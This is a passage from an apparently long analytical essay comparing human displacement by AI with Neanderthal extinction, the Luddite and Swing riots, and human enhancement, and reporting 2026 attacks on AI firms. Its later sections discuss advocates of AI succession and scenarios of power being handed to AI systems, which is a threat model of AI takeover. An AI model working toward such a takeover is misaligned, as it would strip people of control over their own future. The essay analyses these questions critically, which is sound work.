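| 1% | 687 | 17,000 |
| 2% | 342 | 8,500 |
| 3.4% | 200 | 5,000 |
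| 5% | 135 | 3,400 |

Modern humans could have replaced Neanderthals within 5,000 years by raising only slightly more children. For every 100 children that a group of modern humans raised, a group of Neanderthals of the same size would have raised between 96 and 97, and nobody alive at the time could have noticed the difference.

More detailed models give similar results. The archaeologist Ezra Zubrow calculated in 1989 that a difference of about 2 per cent in mortality could have wiped out the Neanderthals in about thirty generations. That is much faster than in the table, partly because a higher risk of death applies again at each stage of life. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman showed in 2017 that modern humans might have needed no advantage. If small bands die out at random, and new ones keep arriving from a larger population in Africa, the newcomers eventually replace the residents by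 chance.

There is little direct evidence of violence between the two groups. A Neanderthal from Shanidar Cave in Iraq had a cut in one rib that Steven Churchill and colleagues thought most consistent with a light throwing spear, a weapon they associated with modern humans. An accident or another Neanderthal could also have caused it. A skull from Saint-Césaire in France has a healed wound from a sharp blade, but nobody can tell who inflicted it. Archaeologists have found no site where modern humans clearly massacred Neanderthals, but they could easily have missed such a site, since they have the remains of only a few hundred Neanderthals from the whole period.

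The models can't settle this, because s covers every cause of having fewer surviving children. Occasional raids that killed 3 or 4 per cent of each generation would produce the same curve as slightly worse hunting. The models do show that a population's disappearance is not, by itself, evidence that anyone set out to destroy it.

### Absorption, and why machines can't do it

Some Neanderthals disappeared as a distinct group by interbreeding with modern humans, leaving descendants whose ancestry was mostly modern human. Neanderthal DNA makes up only 1 to 2 per cent of many people's DNA today. That small share is compatible with complete and peaceful absorption, which would have left about 2 per cent if modern humans outnumbered Neanderthals fifty to one. But the DNA doesn't show how peaceful the mixing was, since children can come from rape and capture as well as from marriage.

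In a society with enhanced people, absorption would mean that enhanced and unenhanced people married and most of their children were enhanced. After enough generations there might be no unenhanced humans left, even though nobody had died early and almost everyone had unenhanced ancestors. This would be much better than what Annas and colleagues feared. Families with members on both sides would also have reasons to oppose a war, though mixed marriages have not always prevented wars.

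Inheritable genetic changes could spread this way without further payment, but implants would require an operation for each child. A mixed family that ran out of money would go back to having unenhanced children, so the two groups would merge only if implants were cheap or somebody else paid for them.

The comparison fails completely for AI systems. Humans and AI systems can't have children together, so humans can't leave biological descendants among the machines. The closest substitute is for individuals to become machines themselves, like Moravec's surgical patient, which would leave out anyone who refused.

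The timescale is different too. If the number of machines doubled every year while the human population stayed the same, humans would go from half of the total to about a thousandth in ten years. In the Neanderthal model, a falling share means falling numbers because both groups depend on the same limited food. But machines don't eat, so humans could become a tiny minority without anyone dying, unless the machines took the land and energy that people need to grow food.

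### Implants and slow enhancement

Real brain implants are far from anything de Garis described. They are mostly medical devices for people who can't move, speak or hear normally. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, put its first device into a patient in January 2024 and had 21 people in its trials two years later. Its first patient learned to move a cursor by thought at about 8 bits a second, slightly slower than the company's engineers using a mouse. Francis Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported in 2023 that a woman with paralysis could produce 62 words a minute through an implant, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. These devices restore part of a lost ability but do not take the patient beyond the normal range.

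Research on memory has come a little closer to enhancement. In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues improved epilepsy patients' scores on a memory test by about a third by stimulating each patient's brain with patterns based on its own activity. But the patients already had electrodes in their heads for medical reasons, and a higher score on a short test falls far short of a general improvement in mental ability.

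Genetic enhancement is no further along. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced in 2018 that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and Article 1 would forbid such editing. Some American companies now help parents choose among embryos by predicted intelligence. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that this would add about 2.5 IQ points on average, though companies have since advertised more. The proposed treaty would allow embryo selection because it does not alter the embryo.

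The most common form of enhancement may be working with AI, which needs no surgery. Somebody who works all day with a capable AI system can do things that an unaided person can't, and can stop using it at any time. This kind of enhancement doesn't change the body and isn't inherited, so it is unlikely to divide humans into two species.

Whether slow enhancement blurs the line between groups depends mainly on who gets it. *Weak transhumanism* defends reaching radical enhancement through moderate steps, with each generation starting from a higher baseline, so that nobody goes through a radical change. If everyone took part, the largest gap at any time would be between the young and the old, and parents rarely turn violent because their children are cleverer than they are. But a family that refused every step would fall further behind each time. If each generation improved by 10 per cent, the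 others would be 2.6 times as capable as that family after ten generations. Small steps can therefore produce the division that Annas and colleagues feared, though more slowly and with more chances to correct it.

Cochlear implants, which send sound signals directly to the hearing nerve, give some idea of how people react to a moderate step. Surgeons have fitted more than a million of them. Hearing people did not panic about cyborgs, and the fiercest opposition came from Deaf people who thought that implanting children would destroy their language and community by absorbing them into hearing society. Some of them called it genocide.

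Implants might also make it easier to single people out, because the surgeons who put them in and the companies that maintain them keep records. A government that wanted a list of enhanced people could start by requesting those records, even if, as de Garis worried, nobody could recognise a Cyborg from the outside.

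## Machine-breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

Historians know a good deal about how English workers reacted when they lost their trades to machines in the early nineteenth century, because magistrates, reporters and spies recorded what they did. The workers revolted twice on a large scale, as Luddites from 1811 and under the name of "Captain Swing" from 1830. The state crushed both movements, but few people died.

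### The Luddites

Luddism began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings at home or in small workshops. The name came from Ned Lud, who had supposedly smashed stocking frames in Leicester in 1779. By 1811 the frame was about two hundred years old, and the knitters accepted it. According to Griffin's *Luddism, Machine-Breaking and the Swing Riots*, they objected to employers who cut their rates, hired untrained workers, paid in goods instead of money and used wide frames to make shoddy stockings. Early in 1811 they removed the wires from some frames and left the wires in churches as hostages for better behaviour by employers. When that failed they started smashing frames, about sixty of them on a single night in March. At Bulwell in November, after a defender shot one of them dead, they still broke every wide frame in an employer's house but left the ordinary frames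 alone.

Machines threatened skilled workers more directly in the north. Yorkshire croppers, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth by hand, attacked shearing frames that did the same job, and crowds in Lancashire attacked power looms. In April 1812 the defenders of a mill at Rawfolds killed two Luddites, and croppers then murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall. De Garis expects similar attacks to lead towards his world war, but the attacks in Yorkshire led to a trial. The Victorian Web records that the authorities at York hanged three men for Horsfall's murder in January 1813 and fourteen other Luddites a week later.

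Horn (2005), in *Machine-breaking in England and France during the Age of Revolution*, counts at least 100 attacks in the Midlands by early 1812, which destroyed about 1,000 of 25,000 stocking frames. The government sent 12,000 troops against the Luddites, more than the Duke of Wellington had when he began his campaign in Portugal and Spain in 1808. In February 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime, and over the next two years the courts hanged more than thirty Luddites.

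### Captain Swing

The threshing machine threatened farm labourers' main winter work, which was beating grain out of its husks with a flail. The flail's swinging stick probably gave Captain Swing his name. Threshing by hand provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-driven machine made each worker about five times as productive, and farmers could hire women and boys to feed it.

On 24 August 1830 about two dozen men attacked a threshing machine near Elham in Kent. The court gave the first machine-breakers only four days in gaol, partly because it feared reprisals, and this encouraged labourers elsewhere. By the end of November the revolt had spread across much of southern and eastern England. Labourers burned barns and haystacks, sent threatening letters signed "Swing", and demanded higher wages and more generous poor relief. Some small farmers joined them, hoping to pay lower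 tithes to the clergy.

Older histories count about 1,500 incidents. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, use a later count of more than 3,000 in 45 counties, with attacks on 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. By their figures, a special commission passed 252 death sentences, but the state commuted most of them. Griffin, citing the historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, gives the final toll as 19 executions, 505 people transported to Australia and 644 imprisoned. Horn counts two people killed by the Luddites and the Swing rioters combined.

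### Did the threshing machines cause the riots?

The labourers of 1830 had other reasons to riot. The harvest was poor, enclosure had taken away common land where they used to graze animals, and news of revolution had arrived from France. To isolate the effect of the machines, Caprettini and Voth searched 60 regional newspapers from 1800 to July 1830 for the words "threshing machine". Most of the results were advertisements for farms that had one and manufacturers' lists of customers. They added machines recorded in official surveys of farming, then compared the locations of machines and riots across 9,674 parishes. Labourers rioted in 26.1 per cent of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6 per cent of those without one.

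This comparison could still mislead. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, which would hide part of the effect, or some unrecorded grievance may have gone along with both machines and riots. Caprettini and Voth therefore turned to the soil. Early threshing machines paid only for wheat, and English farmers preferred to grow wheat on light soil because heavy clay was hard to work. Clay thus kept machines away for reasons that had nothing to do with the mood of the labourers. Before 1830 parishes with heavy soil had been no calmer than others, but in 1830–32 they had fewer riots. If soil affected the riots only through the machines, then comparing a parish that is all heavy soil with one that has none gives

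0.214 fewer riots / 0.033 fewer machines ≈ 6.5 riots per machine.

The estimate of 6.5 riots per machine is implausible if taken literally. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, which would imply 0.40 riots per parish, more than the 0.31 that took place. The estimate is probably too high because most machines never appeared in a newspaper. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had a published advertisement mentioning one. If newspapers mentioned about one machine in nine everywhere, the real effect was nearer 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large given that six parishes in seven had no riot. The method also assumes that wheat-growing parishes had no separate reason to riot in 1830, such as suffering more from the bad harvest.

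Machines did less to cause riots where labourers had other ways to make a living. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the other half. The link was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the commons. Both results are simple correlations, without the soil-based check.

### Why so few people died

New jobs helped some displaced workers, but not reliably. When machines took over cotton spinning in the late eighteenth century, cheap yarn created a boom in handloom weaving, and many spinners became weavers. The power loom then ruined the weavers, and no comparable boom followed. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) finds that handloom weavers' real wages fell by more than half between 1806 and 1820, and that new kinds of work did not become widespread until after about 1850.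 Handloom weaving employed around 240,000 people in the 1820s but perhaps 40,000 in 1850. The new jobs came in time for many weavers' children, but were unlikely to help a weaver who was already forty in 1820.

Poor relief mattered more in the short run. Every English parish had a legal duty to support its poor from a local tax. The economic historian George Boyer reports that spending on relief peaked at 2.7 per cent of national income in 1818–20. Kelly and Ó Gráda (2014) found that the link between low living standards and deaths had weakened greatly in most English parishes by 1650, although people had become no richer. The change coincided with the arrival of systematic poor relief.

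Parliament then cut relief in 1834, which provided something close to a test. *The new poor law and the health of the population of England* estimates that the cuts raised death rates among rural children aged one to four by 8 to 10 per cent and shortened rural life expectancy by 2 to 4 per cent. That would amount to death by deprivation on a small scale, with many thousands of children dying over a decade or two while real wages were rising.

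Farmers also had a selfish reason to keep their labourers alive. Caprettini and Voth found more winter unemployment where threshing machines had spread, but no effect in summer, because farmers still needed men to harvest with sickles and scythes. A parish that let its labourers starve in January would have had too few workers for the August harvest. Boyer argued in a 1990 book that farmers used poor relief to keep seasonal workers, and that other local taxpayers paid part of the cost.

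Between 1832 and 1837, a committee at Petworth in Sussex, where labourers had rioted in 1830, sent about 1,800 poor people to Canada.

Political reform did less for farm labourers. Before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote. Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found in 2015 that places close to Swing riots were more likely to elect supporters of reform in 1831, so the riots probably helped pass the Reform Act of 1832. But the Act gave the labourers nothing, and most waited until 1884 for the vote. The first Parliament elected under the new rules cut poor relief.

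### Why the machines won, mostly

In MIT Sloan Management Review's *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past*, the economist Carl Benedikt Frey argues that political power decided whether societies adopted labour-saving machines. Earlier rulers often blocked them for fear of unrest. The Roman emperor Vespasian, for example, refused to use machines to move columns because of the jobs they would destroy. In Frey's account, British governments were the first to side with inventors, and the Luddites lost because they had no political power.

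Horn's comparison with France supports Frey. French workers broke machines in 1789, at the start of the Revolution, and fear of another uprising discouraged manufacturers from mechanising afterwards. The British government faced no such threat, so it could be ruthless.

The Swing riots fit the argument less well. The labourers had even less political power than the skilled workers of Nottingham, and the state transported hundreds of them, but Griffin reports that threshing machines did not return to general use in many districts until the 1840s. Barns full of grain burned easily, and the government could not post soldiers at every farm. The machines also saved farmers much less than power looms saved mill owners. A politically weak group could therefore keep a machine out of use despite state opposition if the machine was hard to guard and not very profitable.

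### The Scottish Highlands and India

English labourers lost their winter work but were still needed for the harvest, whereas landlords in the Scottish Highlands eventually had no use for many of their tenants. From the later eighteenth century, landlords replaced them with sheep, which brought in more rent and needed only a few shepherds. At first many landlords wanted the evicted families to stay on the coast and burn seaweed for kelp, a source of industrial alkali, and they supported an 1803 law that made emigration more expensive. After kelp prices collapsed in the 1820s, landlords began paying people to leave. They shipped roughly 11,000 overseas in the decade after potato blight struck in 1846, often giving them little choice.

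John Prebble's popular history *The Highland Clearances* (1963) treats the clearances as a betrayal, and some writers have called them ethnic cleansing. The historians T. M. Devine and Eric Richards put more weight on poverty and population growth, which would have driven many people out anyway. Nobody has a reliable count of those who died because of the evictions. Few Highlanders died because of the potato blight, while about a million people died in Ireland. Relief was easier to organise for the Highlands because far fewer people were at risk.

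India's textile workers had no poor law to support them when British factory goods took over much of their market. Karl Marx quoted a governor-general as saying that "the bones of the cotton-weavers are bleaching the plains of India". The economist Amiya Bagchi estimated in 1976 that the share of people in part of Bihar who depended on industry for their living fell from 18.6 per cent around 1810 to 8.5 per cent in 1901, though other historians distrust the early surveys he used. Tirthankar Roy has argued that factories destroyed hand spinning but that many weavers survived by using cheap factory yarn.

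The harm from the decline of India's textile trade is hard to separate from the harm done by famine. The famine of 1876–78 killed roughly five to ten million people. Weavers were among the first to suffer in any famine, because people stop buying cloth when food is expensive. But drought started the 1876–78 famine, historians still argue about how far British policy made it worse, and nobody can say how many of the dead would have lived if the textile trade had stayed strong. India still shows that displaced workers have little protection when there is no relief and few other jobs.

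### Automation, votes and violence today

Recent research links automation to how people vote. Frey, with Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen, found that in 2016 Donald Trump made his largest gains over the previous Republican candidate in places where robots had affected manufacturing most. Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) studied elections in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 and found that people whose jobs were more exposed to robots were more likely to vote for the radical right.

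There is much less research on violence, and most of it concerns lost income in general. Armin Falk and colleagues (2011) found more right-wing extremist crime in German states when unemployment was higher. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas (2013) found that when coffee prices fell, fighting in Colombia increased in the coffee-growing districts, probably because armed groups could recruit poor workers more cheaply. But Eli Berman and colleagues (2011) found that areas of Afghanistan, Iraq and the Philippines with higher unemployment had, if anything, fewer attacks on government forces. The attacks on AI companies in 2026 are too recent to settle whether lost income leads to violence.

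*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) cites the Luddites and the Swing riots as reasons to doubt that people would let AI displace them without a revolt. This doubt seems right, though both movements also show how quickly a determined state can put down a revolt.

### If employers needed no replacement workers

Every English employer who bought a machine in these years still needed someone to work it, even if only a boy to feed in material. The economist David Ricardo wrote in an 1821 letter that there would be no demand for labour if machinery could do all the work. Apart from any effect on wages, the English poor would then have lost much of what protected them. Displaced workers would have had no new trade to enter and no factory town to move to, and farmers who no longer needed them for the harvest would have had no reason to feed them until then.

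Riots would also lose part of their purpose. The Nottinghamshire knitters broke frames to get better terms from employers who still needed them, but an employer who needs no workers has no terms of employment to offer. Workers could still threaten to destroy property, as the Swing rioters did, if owners could not easily guard it. But guarding it might become much easier. In 1812 the government needed 12,000 soldiers, who had to be fed and might have refused to fire, whereas automated guards would not need food or refuse orders.

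Poor relief could survive, but that would depend entirely on politics. Parliament cut relief four years after the largest wave of unrest in English history, while the country still needed its labourers. Unlike those labourers, most of the people whom AI might displace can vote.

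## Advocates of AI succession and attacks on AI companies in 2026

The mill owners whom the Luddites attacked wanted cheaper cloth and did not want machines to run the world. Some prominent people in AI now think machines should run it, or at least that nobody can prevent this. Most of the public disagrees, and in 2026 a few opponents of AI turned to violence. De Garis predicted assassinations and sabotage as an early stage of his war, so it matters what these attackers did and whether others are likely to follow.

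### Who wants machines to take over

The best-known advocate of AI succession is Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for his work on training machines by reward. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, he said that people should prepare for the handover instead of resisting it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that the handover is inevitable. He said that nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can decide to stop, and that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and go beyond the human level. He also said that the most intelligent beings will gain the most resources and power over time.

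Whitby's old objection that the cleverest people don't rule human societies applies to the last step. The first step is also doubtful, since countries with no common government have still phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Even if succession were inevitable, it could be a disaster. Sutton treats this as partly a matter of attitude, since people can be proud of the machines as their offspring or horrified by them as strangers.

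Daniel Faggella, who founded an AI market-research firm, is more demanding. He wants a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that one would rather have it than humanity decide the future of life. Among other things, it would have to be conscious. He has called for international limits on the present race because the winner might build something unworthy. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, summarises Faggella's view as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Shapiro, who used to believe something similar, replies that being superior at various tasks doesn't entitle anyone to take over the cosmos. He also thinks nobody will invest in a replacement for humanity. That second reply is weak because companies can make money by replacing workers one job at a time, so no investor has to fund the replacement of humanity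 as a whole.

Elon Musk's position is less clear. In 2014 he wrote that he hoped humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence, but that this looked increasingly probable. A bootloader is the program that starts a computer and hands control to the main system. On 5 October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". Torres (2026) collected reactions to the post in *Would the Singularity Foment War?*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took it to mean that the world's richest man was ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI also thought Musk meant a successor species. Shapiro paraphrases Musk more mildly, as saying that carbon-based life may be the bootloader for silicon-based life.

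Musk didn't write in his post that humans should die. A bootloader stays on the computer after it runs, so the metaphor could describe a humanity that survives without any influence or one that disappears. Still, he called the idea success in 2026, after plainly worrying about it in 2014.

Few people seem to share this enthusiasm. In a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to superintelligence, 64 per cent said that nobody should build superhuman AI until scientists can show it to be safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it. Only about 5 per cent wanted it as fast as possible. The survey didn't ask about replacing humanity, and some of the 5 per cent presumably wanted AI that would serve people. Torres guesses that about 8.3 billion people, roughly the whole world population, don't want AI to take over. Most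 of them have never been surveyed on the question, but the guess is probably close.

The view may be less rare within the AI industry. Andrew Critch, co-author of the taxonomy of omnicidal futures, recalled in 2024 that more than 5 per cent of the AI professionals he had discussed extinction with found it morally acceptable, and that about another 5 per cent thought it would be good. These figures rest on his memory of his own conversations. Industry leaders mostly reject the idea in public. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote in November 2026 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

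### Replacement by machines or by former humans

Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley, thinks the phrase "AI succession" obscures a larger group. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, distinguishes people who want independent machines to displace humanity from people who want to become its successors themselves, by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has argued that humans need to merge with machines to survive, and has signed up with a company that hopes to preserve brains for copying. Neither fact makes him a successionist in Sutton's or Faggella's sense, though Sutton counts augmented humans among possible successors.

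The two groups can describe the same future in different words. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, Shapira interviewed the commentator Prakash Narayanan, who gave a 5 per cent chance that every human body will have been discarded for silicon by 2050 and a zero per cent chance of doom. These estimates are consistent only if moving into silicon counts as survival.

Torres argues that ordinary humans would die out either way, because enhanced successors would find them useless and want the resources they consume. Torres therefore does not believe a promise of peaceful coexistence. This conclusion is hasty, since the Gulf monarchies supported most of their citizens without needing their work. Whether the successors would do the same depends on what they value and on whether ordinary humans still hold property or votes. Torres is right, though, that calling the successors "us" does not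 protect people who refuse to become one of them.

The distinction also affects who would resist. If independent machines took over, the rich would lose their position along with everyone else. People who expect to join the successors have much less reason to object, and they may be the richest and most influential people.

### The attacks of April and September 2026

The first attack was over a data centre, a large building full of computers that run AI systems. According to Good Morning America (2026), a city commission in Indianapolis approved the project on 1 April with the support of the councillor Ron Gibson. On 6 April someone fired 13 shots at Gibson's front door and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson and his son were unhurt. Police told CBS News that the shooting was targeted, but they had not identified a suspect. Gibson continued to support the project, and according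 to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026), this was the first violence in the widespread local opposition to data centres. The note makes the immediate motive clear, but not whether the shooter cared about AI or only about the building.

Four days later someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. In a sworn statement, the FBI agent Alexis Villalobos (2026, *Criminal Complaint*) alleges that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit bottle at two neighbouring houses owned by Altman at about 3:37 a.m. and set fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Nobody was injured. Police say they found incendiary devices, kerosene and a document listing the names and addresses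 of AI executives and investors on him. One part of the document was titled "Some more words on the matter of our impending ...".

Prosecutors in California charged him with eight offences, including the attempted murder of Altman and of a security guard. He pleaded not guilty. The state charges carry 19 years to life in prison, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). Federal prosecutors added charges of attempting to destroy property with explosives, which carries five to 20 years, and of possessing an unregistered firearm. The firearm charge refers to the firebomb, which federal law classes as a firearm. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) said prosecutors would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed he meant to change public policy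 or coerce officials.

Much of the dispute is about what he intended and how ill he was. The document says that he "killed /attempted to kill" Altman, and prosecutors say he spent weeks planning and brought a gun from Texas. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) reports that his lawyer called the case "a property crime at best". The lawyer also says he was acutely psychotic. The judge who kept him in custody accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but found clear evidence that he was dangerous, according to Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home*. Maxwell (2026) reported in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* that in June police were still looking for a woman who had phoned his hotel on his behalf and might have helped him. In July a judge set a preliminary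 hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). No court had yet ruled on his guilt.

Two days after the firebombing, police arrested a man and a woman in their twenties for allegedly firing a gun outside Altman's house. The Week's *AI* gives no motive, so the shots may have been unrelated to AI.

In September vandals damaged the offices of Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, and the building of an AI company nearby. Wilkins (2026) calls this a ransacking in *Protestors Ransack AI Lab*, but the police described smashed windows and graffiti. One slogan read "burn the data centers". The police thought about ten people took part, which makes this the most organised of the attacks. They questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions.

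Abrams (2026), in *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, sees an accelerating trend and counts an alleged plot to attack a martial-arts event at the White House with explosive drones as part of it. The plot's link to AI is thin. One suspect had allegedly been in touch with a group whose complaints included data centres' water use. Threats are even harder to read as a trend, because American local officials were already receiving many. Princeton University's Bridging Divides Initiative counted about 600 incidents of threats and harassment against them in 2024, over all kinds of issues.

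### Lawful opposition

Planning objections have cost the industry far more than firebombs have. Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, tracks local resistance in the United States. In its first report, it counted $64 billion of projects that opponents had helped to block ($18 billion) or delay ($46 billion) by March 2025, and 142 groups campaigning in 24 states. In its next report, it counted another $98 billion blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. By August 2026, Wilkins reports, opposition threatened about $130 billion of investment.

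These totals somewhat exaggerate the opponents' power because they include the full announced value of every project, even some that will go ahead later or that had other problems. Still, residents were getting results. The Week reports that voters in Festus, Missouri, removed local politicians who had approved a data centre, and by June, Abrams had counted 14 states considering a temporary halt to construction.

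Most of these campaigners object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, not to AI succession, and many would presumably accept the same computers in another county. But they have drawn as much attention as the Swing rioters could get only by burning barns. They have also shown that AI's physical infrastructure needs local consent, which gives residents some leverage as long as councils and courts can still stop construction.

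### What moved the attackers

Mauro Lubrano, who studies political violence at the University of Bath, says hostility to technology runs through several ideologies. Far-right ecofascists share it with radical environmentalists on the left, and it helped to motivate Kaczynski, who fitted neither camp. In The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech's figureheads*, Lubrano also objected to calling the recent attackers lone wolves, because they belong to online communities that share and reinforce their ideas. The same article found no demonstrable ties between the attacks, but strangers can take the same idea from the same websites without forming an organisation. Police would then have no group to infiltrate.

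Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, another scholar of political violence, looks for the grievances that lead to it. In Abrams's summary of his framework, AI feeds violence by changing the economy, changing who holds power in the state, and damaging social and personal life. Each grievance is worse because nobody is clearly responsible when AI does harm and because the technology changes faster than governments can respond. The framework fits the Indianapolis shooting fairly well if the shooter was angry about a decision that residents couldn't reverse. It fits the Altman case less well, because Moreno-Gama's document was about extinction rather than jobs or local power.

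People disagree about whether warnings of extinction are partly to blame. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter about panic over AI, told The Straits Times that such warnings radicalise the most vulnerable. Ball said the groups calling for a pause had used language that could obviously lead to violence. Those groups condemned the attack. PauseAI said Moreno-Gama had posted about 34 messages on its forum over two years, none openly calling for violence, according to Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026). Stop AI said he had asked whether he could discuss violence on its forum. Moderators told him this would get him banned, and he never came back.

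Others blame the people promoting AI. The experts in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (Combs, 2026) argue that describing AI as inevitable makes people desperate. Sutton's case for succession is an especially clear example of that language. AI executives have also warned of extinction, so it would be odd to blame only their critics for the idea.

If the document is Moreno-Gama's, talk of extinction probably did shape his choice of target. He might still have been violent without it, because psychosis often takes its content from whatever a person has been reading. Millions of people have heard the same warnings and attacked nobody. The Indianapolis note and the reported Montreal slogan mention only data centres. The warnings could be true even if they risk inspiring violence, and if they are true, keeping quiet would be far more dangerous than giving them.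 It is reasonable to ask only that people who give them rule out violence clearly and often, as these groups did.

Online admirers compared the attackers to Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering the head of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. Moreno-Gama had written about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", The Week reports. Mangione has since pleaded guilty to federal stalking charges, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Luigi Mangione's state murder trial adjourned* (2026). Such admiration could matter more than any argument about AI, because it offers a lonely person fame.

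### Would handing power to AI cause a war?

In October 2026 Torres proposed that handing power to AI might itself lead to war, while stressing that this was a hypothesis and not a recommendation. Torres was criticizing "AI 2040", a scenario in which people willingly give power to trustworthy AI systems, and objected that its supporters haven't thought about how the transition would happen when nearly everyone on Earth opposes it. Unlike de Garis's prediction, Torres's hypothesis doesn't require a large Cosmist party, because a tiny group that controlled the technology would be enough to provoke everyone else.

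Opposition alone, however, does not predict violence well. If the Future of Life Institute's survey is right, more than 160 million American adults want superhuman AI delayed or banned, but the known attacks of 2026 involved about fifteen people, most of them in Canada.

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in 1978 why such gaps can last for a long time and then close suddenly. Suppose that 100 people are in a square. One will riot alone, a second will riot if one other person does, a third if two others do, and so on up to the last, who needs to see 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins, and soon all 100 are rioting. But if the second person needs to see two others rioting instead of one, nobody follows the first. The two crowds are almost equally angry, so a survey would not distinguish them. Fifteen attackers could therefore be followed by many more or by none.

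Attacks on AI companies are still far from a war. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a standard source for researchers, counts an armed conflict only when fighting between a government and an organised opponent kills at least 25 people in a year. The attacks have so far involved no such organisation and killed nobody. To fight a war, opponents of AI companies would need leaders, money, weapons, and somewhere to hide from the police.

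Even groups that have these things seldom get far. Seth Jones and Martin Libicki studied 648 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006. Of the 268 that had ended without splintering, 43 per cent moved into ordinary politics, police and intelligence services broke up 40 per cent, and only 10 per cent won. Radical environmentalists are the closest American precedent. Jennifer Carson, Gary LaFree and Laura Dugan counted 1,069 criminal incidents by environmental and animal-rights extremists between 1970 and 2007, nearly all of them against property, and no war followed. Studies of wars also miss most failed attempts to start one. Janet Lewis found that most rebel groups in Uganda collapsed while still small, often before anyone outside the country had heard of them.

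Anger also doesn't predict civil war very well. James Fearon and David Laitin examined 127 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999. They found that poverty strongly predicted where wars broke out, and that ethnic diversity, inequality and lack of democracy added little once they took income into account. They estimated that a very poor country had about an 18 per cent chance of a civil war starting within ten years, compared with about 1 per cent for a country near the top of the income range. The countries that lead in AI are mostly rich, or have strong states, or both.

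Northern Ireland shows that a rich country can suffer sustained political violence. A peaceful civil rights campaign began there in the 1960s, and the conflict that followed killed about 3,500 people. The British government helped turn protest into war by imprisoning suspects without trial in 1971, and soldiers made the conflict worse in January 1972 by shooting unarmed marchers in Derry. Recruits joined the IRA, an armed organisation that already existed and had a community to shelter it. Opponents of AI have no such organisation or community. But Abrams reports that American police have begun monitoring opponents of data centres as a possible security threat. Treating residents at a planning meeting like terrorists is one of the few ways a government could help the violent minority grow.

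A handover to AI could also weaken the link between wealth and peace. Fearon and Laitin think that rich countries avoid civil war mainly because their governments are strong enough to police their territory. Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler, in a 2004 study, put more weight on potential recruits, who have too much to lose by joining a rebellion if they earn a good wage. In the past these explanations mostly led to the same predictions, since countries with strong governments usually had well-paid workers too. An automated economy could have a very strong government and a population with no wages at all. If Fearon and Laitin are right, rebellion would remain rare there. If Collier and Hoeffler are right, it would become more common, but rebels would face machines that can fight without pay. Either way, the absence of war would not guarantee that the population was safe, because a government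 that nobody could resist could let people starve.

The deadliest version of Torres's war would need few rebels, because both sides would already have armies. In 1861 the American Civil War grew out of the secession of whole states, and in Spain in 1936 part of the army turned against the government. A government that announced a transfer of power to AI might split its officials and officers in the same way, and would give opponents a deadline. Other countries might also act before the transfer. Zweibelson (2023) suggests that a single AI with authority over a whole society could end war, or start a catastrophic one between those who have such a system and those still trying to build theirs.

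## Horses, wages and the human population

A population could lose its livelihood to machines and then shrink without the fighting that de Garis and Torres describe. Most working horses disappeared this way in the twentieth century, and economists have often asked whether the same could happen to human workers.

### What happened to the horses

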